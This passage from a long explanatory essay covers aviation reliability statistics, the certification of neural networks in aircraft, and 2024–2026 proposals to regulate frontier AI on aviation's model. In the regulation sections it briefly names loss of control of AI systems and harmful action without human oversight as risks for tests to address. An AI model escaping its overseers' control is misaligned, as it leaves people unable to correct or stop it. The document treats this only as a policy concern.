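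This protects passengers only if someone finds the damage before another part fails. Atkinson and colleagues found that a crack in the Comet's skin had used up about 90% of its life by the time it was a quarter of an inch long. They could see cracks that small because they had removed the paint and knew where to look, and they doubted that inspectors would do as well in normal service.

A designer can also be wrong about how a structure will fail. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost much of its cabin roof in flight after many small cracks along a joint linked up, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had expected a tear to stop at the next frame and release the pressure through a small opening. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer uses this accident to argue that some accidents are unavoidable.

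### One failure in a billion hours

Kussner and Thalau had complained in 1932 that a factor of safety does not give the probability of failure. British regulators used a target probability of failure for automatic landing in the 1960s, and by the 1980s European and American regulators applied such targets to aircraft systems generally, including controls and hydraulics.

The best-known target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, came from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

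(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The number 100 was a convenient assumption. The target applies to each type of failure separately, so an aircraft that only just met it for all 100 could suffer a catastrophic system failure every 10 million hours. The target does not cover pilots' mistakes or bad maintenance, and the main structure has its own fatigue rules. The calculation also does not normally include a probability for design errors, which engineers have to prevent or find by other means.

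Engineers can reach such a low figure by duplicating parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Downer argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that this duplication, called redundancy, shapes how regulators assess every complex system. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong answer if one event can disable both parts. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on another more likely.

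### How much a test without failures can prove

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of failure, p, in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of p so high that a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np is about 3, and:

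p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If each flight hour counts as a trial, the A321XLR's 900 hours of test flying, even without a failure, could show only that catastrophic failures happened less than once in 300 hours. To support a rate below one in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 342,000 years to do that, and 1,000 aircraft would take 342 years. One billion hours would not be enough, because a system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through them without a failure.

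Splitting test hours among many aircraft works only if the chance of failure stays constant, but fatigue makes it rise as an aircraft ages. Flying each of 1,000 new Comets ten times would have added up to 10,000 flights without showing what happens to a cabin on its 900th flight.

### Butler and Finelli on software

Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input exposes a fault that was there from the start. Inputs arrive more or less at random, so engineers can still describe the failures statistically. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies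 for 114 years, to expect a single failure. The same arithmetic applies to anything tested only by its inputs and outputs, including an AI model.

Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to avoid so much testing. The first was to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers repair each fault they find, then extend the curve. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But a flight-control program handling 10 inputs a second could fail on only about three in a million billion inputs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

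Another possibility is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the computer follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people make similar mistakes, especially on the difficult parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

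More reliable programs would make such an experiment harder to interpret. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. If the engineers then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate several hundred times too low.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test are an exception. Testers could check a program in about 16 days if it handles one input a month in normal use. The exception does not cover flight controls, which have to respond many times a second.

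The argument shows that testing cannot measure such reliability, but a program may still have it. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, though the specification may be wrong. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard for airborne software gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

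### Downer's explanation of reliable airliners

Airliners nevertheless turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) attributes this to slow design change and lessons from past failures rather than to the calculations. Manufacturers, for instance, put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Because designs change slowly, regulators can judge a new airliner largely by how similar ones have performed. Investigators look for the cause of each failure, and engineers correct it in later aircraft. These corrections remain useful only as long as the design stays much the same.

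A long service record is better at confirming the reliability of a whole aircraft than of its parts. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 15 million flight hours annually. By the 3 ÷ n rule, two years without a catastrophic system failure would support a total failure rate below one in 10 million hours. Supporting a rate below one in a billion hours for any single system would take 200 years without a catastrophic failure of that system.

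Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, as an example of what happens without gradual change. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, and he calls it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. But one crash is weak evidence. The 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, so Concorde may have been unlucky. Its perfect record before the crash was also weak evidence that it was reliable.

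Other researchers dispute how gradual the changes have been. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is about what counts as radical. His reply would be more convincing if he had a way to measure the size of a change before knowing how it turned out. Without one, people can call a change small or large depending on whether the new design succeeded or failed.

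Downer accepts that a change that looks small can also be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since 1968, yet two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after new software repeatedly pushed the nose down. A good record also depends on the factory continuing to build the aircraft properly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls it ominous that such a simple and preventable error could endanger an airliner.

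Downer probably underestimates what tests can find. The tank test at Farnborough exposed the Comet's weakness within weeks, and a similar test on a complete cabin in 1951 might have done so before the aircraft carried any passengers. A good test can find a fault that appears after 3,000 flights. For much rarer faults, the industry has had to rely on service experience, and the first people to fly in a new type of aircraft bear more of the risk.

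## Certifying machine learning in aircraft, 2018 to 2026

Nobody can test software for billions of hours, so aviation regulators judge it mainly by how a company wrote and checked it. They now have to decide whether this approach can work for neural networks, which nobody writes line by line. Their efforts to certify these networks are probably the most direct evidence of whether aviation's methods suit AI. Aircraft are also a fairly easy test of those methods, because a network in an aircraft usually performs one narrow task.

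### How DO-178C works

Companies that want approval for airborne software generally follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. A company first works out what would happen if the software failed, and this determines the assurance level. Software is level A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence and more independent checking.

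Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that, at level A, programmers must connect the requirements for the whole system to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones, and finally to the code. Suppose an aircraft has to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. A high-level requirement might be to sound a horn below 500 feet unless the wheels are locked down. A low-level requirement would specify which readings to compare and how often, and a few lines of code would compare them. Testers would then try heights just above and below 500 feet, with the wheels locked and unlocked.

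Using these links, an auditor can check that every requirement leads to code and tests, and that every line of code leads back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works, because nobody has decided what it should do or checked that it does only that. These checks give reviewers good reason to believe that the software does what the requirements specify and nothing else, but they do not give a failure rate.

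### Why a runway detector breaks the chain

Suppose a company wants a program to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The system requirement, to locate the runway in daylight from up to three miles away, is easy to write. But nobody knows how to write rules about pixels that identify a runway and still work in rain or low sun, so the company trains a neural network. People mark the runway in thousands of pictures, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are close to the marked ones.

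Even a small black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 brightness values. If the first layer of a neural network has 100 nodes, each connected to every pixel, that layer alone has a million weights. An auditor cannot trace any one of them to the requirement it serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, describes the links between requirements and weights as broken, because the designer cannot derive the weights from the higher-level requirements or explain how the weights satisfy those requirements.

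The rule against unnecessary code also stops working. If most of the training pictures show mown grass beside the runway, the network may come to depend partly on the grass. No particular line of code causes this unintended dependence, so a reviewer has nothing to delete. The network could pass its tests at grassy airports and fail at one in a desert. Running every line of code in a test does not help either, because a single picture can run the whole program without showing how the network would handle a wet runway at dusk.

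Machine learning can be hard to certify even when it involves no randomness. Zietsman points out that language models can give different answers to the same question because they choose words partly at random, but a runway detector with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same picture every time. The FAA considers the software that runs such a network entirely traditional, so engineers can use ordinary methods to check that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. They still can't tell from the weights whether the answer will be right for a picture they haven't tried.

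### Replacing the broken links

Under the methods now in development, a company first defines an operating domain, the conditions in which the system must work. For the runway detector, these might be paved runways, daylight, three miles' visibility and a normal angle of approach. The domain restricts how pilots can use the system, much like an aircraft's operating limits, and engineers use it to work out what data they need. If they divide it into four kinds of light, five of weather, three runway surfaces and ten distances, they have 600 combinations to cover. Testing each combination with 50 pictures would take 30,000 pictures.

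The data needs some of the scrutiny that programmers used to give to code. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a company selected, labelled and protected its data, and whether the data represents real conditions. A picture with the runway marked in the wrong place is like a mistaken requirement, except that it may be one of thousands and go unnoticed.

Engineers also set statistical bounds on performance instead of expecting exact behaviour. If the detector finds the runway in all 30,000 test pictures, then by the 3 ÷ n rule its failure rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That bound is still far above one in a billion, and the rule assumes that the pictures are independent. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would collect 30,000 during ten approaches of 100 seconds each. But all the pictures from one approach show the same runway in much the same light, so the evidence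 would be closer to ten tests than to 30,000.

Mathematical theory can set a limit on how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA accepts that these limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Proofs can do better for small networks. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but its computing time rises exponentially with network size.

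Another approach is to accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and have conventional software catch the errors. A monitor for the runway detector could compare the network's answer with the runway position given by satellite navigation and an airport map. If the two differed by too much, the monitor would reject the answer and tell the pilot to abandon the landing. The monitor's rules are simple enough to trace, so programmers could write it under DO-178C.

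If the network gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 approaches, and the monitor missed one in 1,000 of these, a dangerous answer would go undetected once in 10 million approaches. The monitor's miss rate depends on how large an error it tolerates. On a runway 45 metres wide, the edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline, so a monitor that tolerates errors of 30 metres could fail every time to catch an answer that puts the aircraft off the runway.

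The FAA asks why an aircraft shouldn't use a backup system all the time if the backup can guarantee safety. One answer is that the backup may be safe but not very useful. Abandoning the landing is a good response to an occasional bad reading, but an aircraft that did it on every approach would eventually run out of fuel, so the network still has to be right most of the time.

### The American and European positions

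The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for AI that stays fixed after training, which it calls "learned" AI. The regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, regardless of how the software was made. The FAA accepts that its more detailed guidance on software is not adequate. A company may train a new version on data from aircraft in service, but it must show that each version is safe before aircraft use it, which limits how quickly it can release updates.

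The FAA's other category is "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A runway detector that adjusted its weights after every landing would soon differ from the one the FAA had approved, and copies on different aircraft would differ from one another. Since nobody could check each version, the company would have to show that the learning process itself was safe. In 2024 the FAA left this problem to researchers and gave it a lower priority.

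The FAA wants companies to begin using learned AI where a failure would do less harm, such as in small drones, and then work up. AIA, an American aerospace industry association, also favours starting with lower-risk uses. In 2024, the FAA thought agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. Meanwhile, it sets criteria with each applicant separately.

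The FAA planned to draft a general policy statement by the end of 2024 and to issue papers on particular uses in early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, so a policy on AI had either passed the comment stage or not reached it.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information, and Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It proposes specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2.

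The proposal was not yet law in the autumn of 2026. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it was expected in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

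Both regulators are leaving some of the technical detail to a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, its American partner. Since 2019 the committee has been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft and had moved the target to 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning were due in June 2027.

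### PilotEye

The regulators have been trying out their ideas on PilotEye, which uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne, an American avionics company, applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. Daedalean, which developed the network, aimed for assurance level C.

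By June 2025 the FAA and EASA had finished two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) forecast approval by the end of that year. In October, AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. The defence company Destinus then bought Daedalean. Aerospace Testing International's January 2026 report of the sale described Daedalean's technology as "certified" but did not identify an approval. Neither regulator appears to have announced one since.

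Five years after the application, PilotEye has taken about as long as a large aircraft usually takes to certify. Some of that time is due to PilotEye being first, since Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that nobody had tried the new methods in practice before. But PilotEye is a relatively easy case because if it misses another aircraft, the pilot may still see it, as long as having PilotEye hasn't made the pilot look out of the window less.

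### A safety net for collision avoidance

Standards bodies published the requirements for ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, in 2018. Its designers used a computer to score each possible instruction in each situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the situation in a table of these scores and gives the pilot the instruction with the highest score.

The table is too big for the computers on current aircraft. The raw version takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a much reduced version for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight-management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

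Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, ran their networks on every situation in the table. They stored the situations the networks got wrong, with the right answers, in a second table. In flight, a checking program looks in this table of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The researchers call the combination a safety net. They built one for each of two simplified, open-source systems, after comparing networks of different sizes and designs.

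| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The network and its table of exceptions together agreed with the original table in every situation. They would do so however bad the network was, because a worse network only makes the table of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's proposed objectives without any statistical estimate, since they had checked every input in the original table.

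The guarantee does not cover situations between the entries. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the other aircraft, which would be 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and the system rounds to the nearest one. At a distance of 20,000 feet, an aircraft 4.5 degrees from the nearest bearing is nearly 1,600 feet to one side of the position the system uses. A 2021 version of the method proved agreement across whole regions instead of single points, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

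The paper makes the saving in memory look more impressive than it is. It compares the safety nets with the 4 gigabytes needed for ACAS X, but the simplified systems have far fewer situations. A plain list of the best instruction for each situation, at one byte per instruction, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two instructions into each byte would shrink the vertical list to about 17 MiB. Compression might be more useful for a full-scale horizontal system, which would have over a billion situations in each part, but the researchers did not train networks on tables that large.

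The method also requires a complete table of right answers before training begins. Collision avoidance has one because a few numbers describe each encounter. A runway detector works from pictures, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nobody can list the right answer for each, so engineers will have to rely on samples, monitors and experience in service to certify a runway detector.

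## Proposals to regulate AI as aircraft are regulated, 2020 to 2026

Slow progress in certifying neural networks for aircraft was already a worry in 2020, when Will Hunt wrote a report on AI and aviation safety for a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Hunt wanted aviation regulators to write rules for AI. Later authors instead proposed aviation's rules as a model for regulating AI in general.

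In Fortune (2020), Hunt gave the example of Andy Taylor, an air traffic controller at Heathrow. Taylor wanted an AI system to notice when each aircraft had left the runway, a simple task that distracts controllers from other work. His biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for such a system. Boeing, Airbus and others expected rules eventually, so they hesitated to invest in products that the rules might exclude. Hunt concluded that good regulation could speed up innovation, but that the work could take decades unless regulators got more resources. PilotEye's five-year wait is consistent with this forecast. According to a summary by Gupta (2020), Hunt's report recommended starting with uses such as route planning and moving to flight control later, much as the FAA now intends.

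Hunt's economic argument works less well for general-purpose AI. Air traffic controllers can't use an unapproved system, so it can't reach the market until there are rules for approving it. A company can release a new chatbot without such rules. Requiring approval would add a barrier for that company, so the requirement has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

### The "Certified Safe" scheme

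*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's type-certificate process to frontier models. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration whose permission a developer would need at the end of each of five phases: ideation, preparation for training, training, compliance testing, and use after release.

During ideation, the company reports how much computing it plans to use. The process covers only models that need more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations per second, would take about 116 days to do that many. No model had reached the threshold when the proposal appeared.

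The company then applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of its data centres, and predicts how well the model will score on tests at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the predictions. The company has good reason to be accurate, because it has to pay for unnecessary security if it overestimates the scores, and the board may pause the training if it underestimates them.

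During training, the company compares the model's scores with the predictions. The board could stop the training if, for example, the model matched the world's best model a third of the way through and was still improving quickly. Meanwhile, the company and the regulator write the model's certification basis and plan an experiment for each requirement.

Aviation requirements can be very exact. Once a two-engined airliner is 400 feet above the take-off surface, American rules require it to be able to climb at least 12 feet for every 1,000 feet it travels forward. The nearest equivalent in *Certified Safe* is a requirement for a low enough rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. The proposal does not attempt a full list of requirements, which would probably be longer than the proposal.

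Writing the requirements during training would save months, since the FAA and its applicants finish their planning before the tests begin. But the regulator would be setting pass marks while seeing the model's scores, and the company would have an interest in marks its model could reach.

After training, the company runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which. If the model fails a requirement, the company can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use. A model for a laboratory's own trusted staff might face fewer requirements on bias than one for the public. Finally, the regulator issues a "model deployment card", which lists the permitted uses much as an aircraft's certificate sets operating limits.

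Tests, inspections and incident reports would continue after release. The rules on changes would be looser than in aviation, where American manufacturers in the 1930s had to submit every revised drawing for approval. A company that retrained a released model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator, but could usually keep the model in service while some of the tests were repeated. Speed matters when people are already exploiting a weakness, although a hurried repair can introduce a new fault.

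*Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to its own scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that they need much more work:

- catching companies that use an unapproved model internally;
- writing a complete list of requirements;
- proving that a model meets them;
- keeping the computing threshold useful as training methods improve;
- avoiding delays that would cost the United States its lead in AI.

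Certification consists mostly of a list of requirements and proof that a model meets them. The scheme therefore sets out a detailed procedure for applying a standard that nobody has written. The Paris Convention of 1919 also provided for certification without a written standard.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

Amodei's essay of June 2026 explains why he had not asked for such rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He feared that a law written then would create pointless work and miss the main risks. He had learned from Anthropic's voluntary rules that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers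 to disclose their tests, hoping that the disclosures would help legislators write better rules later.

He thinks that time has come, mainly because Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He now compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the *Certified Safe* threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

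The developer would run its own tests and publish a report on the risks at least every six months. Within six months after the law is enacted, it would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and publish its own opinion. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency could eventually take over the job.

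The essay calls for a power to block unsafe models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency to have it from the first day. The framework is more cautious. It offers legislators a range of options and says they could start with a lighter version. In the version it describes most fully, an agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
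- the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

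Anthropic also lists possible limits on this power. Legislators could make the agency go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast appeal. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company for political reasons. But the last one would prevent the agency from acting if its scientists thought a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus and a qualified evaluator disagreed. The FAA, by contrast, decides for itself whether an aircraft complies.

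Unlike aircraft certification, which keeps an aircraft on the ground until the FAA approves it, Anthropic's framework would also let a developer release a model unless the agency had found a violation. The agency's power to restrict models already in use is closer to an airworthiness directive than to a type certificate.

Amodei expects even the comparison with aircraft to stop fitting, perhaps soon, because the most powerful systems may come to threaten humanity as a whole, like nuclear material that people could turn into weapons. Governments might then need stricter measures, but he does not want to write them yet, for the same reason that he did not want binding rules in 2024. He acknowledges that waiting is risky, since Congress can take several years to act and AI changes enormously in that time. A law designed for today's models might come into force after the next danger had arrived.

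### Rival designs in the summer of 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June created only a voluntary review, but he had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The final order also cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft.

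The administration intervened that month anyway, effectively restricting the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme. The main purpose of a certification basis is to let developers know beforehand what would satisfy the government, and they cannot know this without a published standard. Developers may therefore have preferred a law with clear limits to more interventions of this kind.

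OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also dated 2 June, proposes a federal framework built on existing state laws and on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A commentary of the same title by Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) explains that developers would have to submit models to CAISI before release, but that CAISI could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

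American drug regulation began with a similar deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to reject one. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. A deadline protects companies from officials who never reply, but an agency with too few staff to meet it may let a dangerous product through by default.

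Drug approval is also a possible model for AI, and *Certified Safe* borrows from it. A drug company needs permission before each phase of its trials, so the FDA can stop a project long before the product is ready to sell. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything resembling "an FDA for AI", according to Axios.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the federal government oversees. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones,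 so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

| Design | Who tests | Testing before release | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Federal agencies | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Nobody |
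| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Compulsory, with a deadline | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, with regular reviews by an independent evaluator | By the developer; outside reviews need not precede each release | An agency or a court, after a violation |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | The body, once its tests are compulsory |

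Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios reports that the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

Hassabis's proposed sequence is the closest to that of American aviation, where the insurers' voluntary scheme came before the federal one. Voluntary AI testing has started from a much stronger position than the insurers' scheme did, because all five major American developers already take part. But it still depends on each developer's willingness to submit a model that might do badly.

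His standards body would also resemble Britain's Air Registration Board, most of whose members came from the industries it dealt with. Hassabis wants independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but does not say how many seats the big laboratories would hold. Their share of seats would matter much more once the body could keep a competitor's model off the market.

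### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No American law yet requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

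Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The government writes the minimum requirements for aviation, but AI developers largely write their own, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The criticism seems slightly unfair to Anthropic's proposal, which would let an agency act if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

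These laws may have passed because the states were cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

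The discussion draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The definition sets a threshold for the amount of harm but not for its likelihood. Aviation also has a numerical target for likelihood, which is one failure in a billion hours.

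According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, went to a House committee on 23 July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks (summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This is the part of the bill most like the Air Commerce Act, which also left the detailed rules to an official in the Commerce Department.

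Democrats won control of both houses in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### Tests and assessors that do not yet exist

Khan mainly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for depending on things nobody has built. There are no agreed methods for measuring a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, are harder to measure because people have not agreed on what to measure. Anthropic's four risks include loss of control and automated research, so the same objection applies to about half of its list.

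She worries most that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready. Those tests might take years to develop, and in the meantime developers would be subject to neither. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. A statute could meet that condition on paper while the agency still had no working tests. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the override until the agency had published its tests.

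Anthropic admits that no mature profession of independent evaluators exists, and proposes public or pooled funding to create one. In the meantime, it wants evaluators to give an informed opinion, which does not require an agreed test. A law could require such opinions fairly soon, but they would give developers no pass mark to design for. Hassabis would instead keep testing voluntary until the methods had been shown to work. *Certified Safe* argues that requiring approval would itself produce better tests, because developers could not sell their models without them. Khan questions whether a private profession is needed at all, since with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

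Aviation gives some support to starting with imperfect tests, since the first American type certificates relied on crude formulas and short flights. But engineers already knew how to test a wing's strength, so the government could ask for a stress analysis and evaluate it. It had no comparable way to measure handling, so its rules on handling were weak. AI rules written now might be just as uneven, with useful tests of hacking skill, for example, but little more than opinions on loss of control.

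### Whether the rules would favour the largest companies

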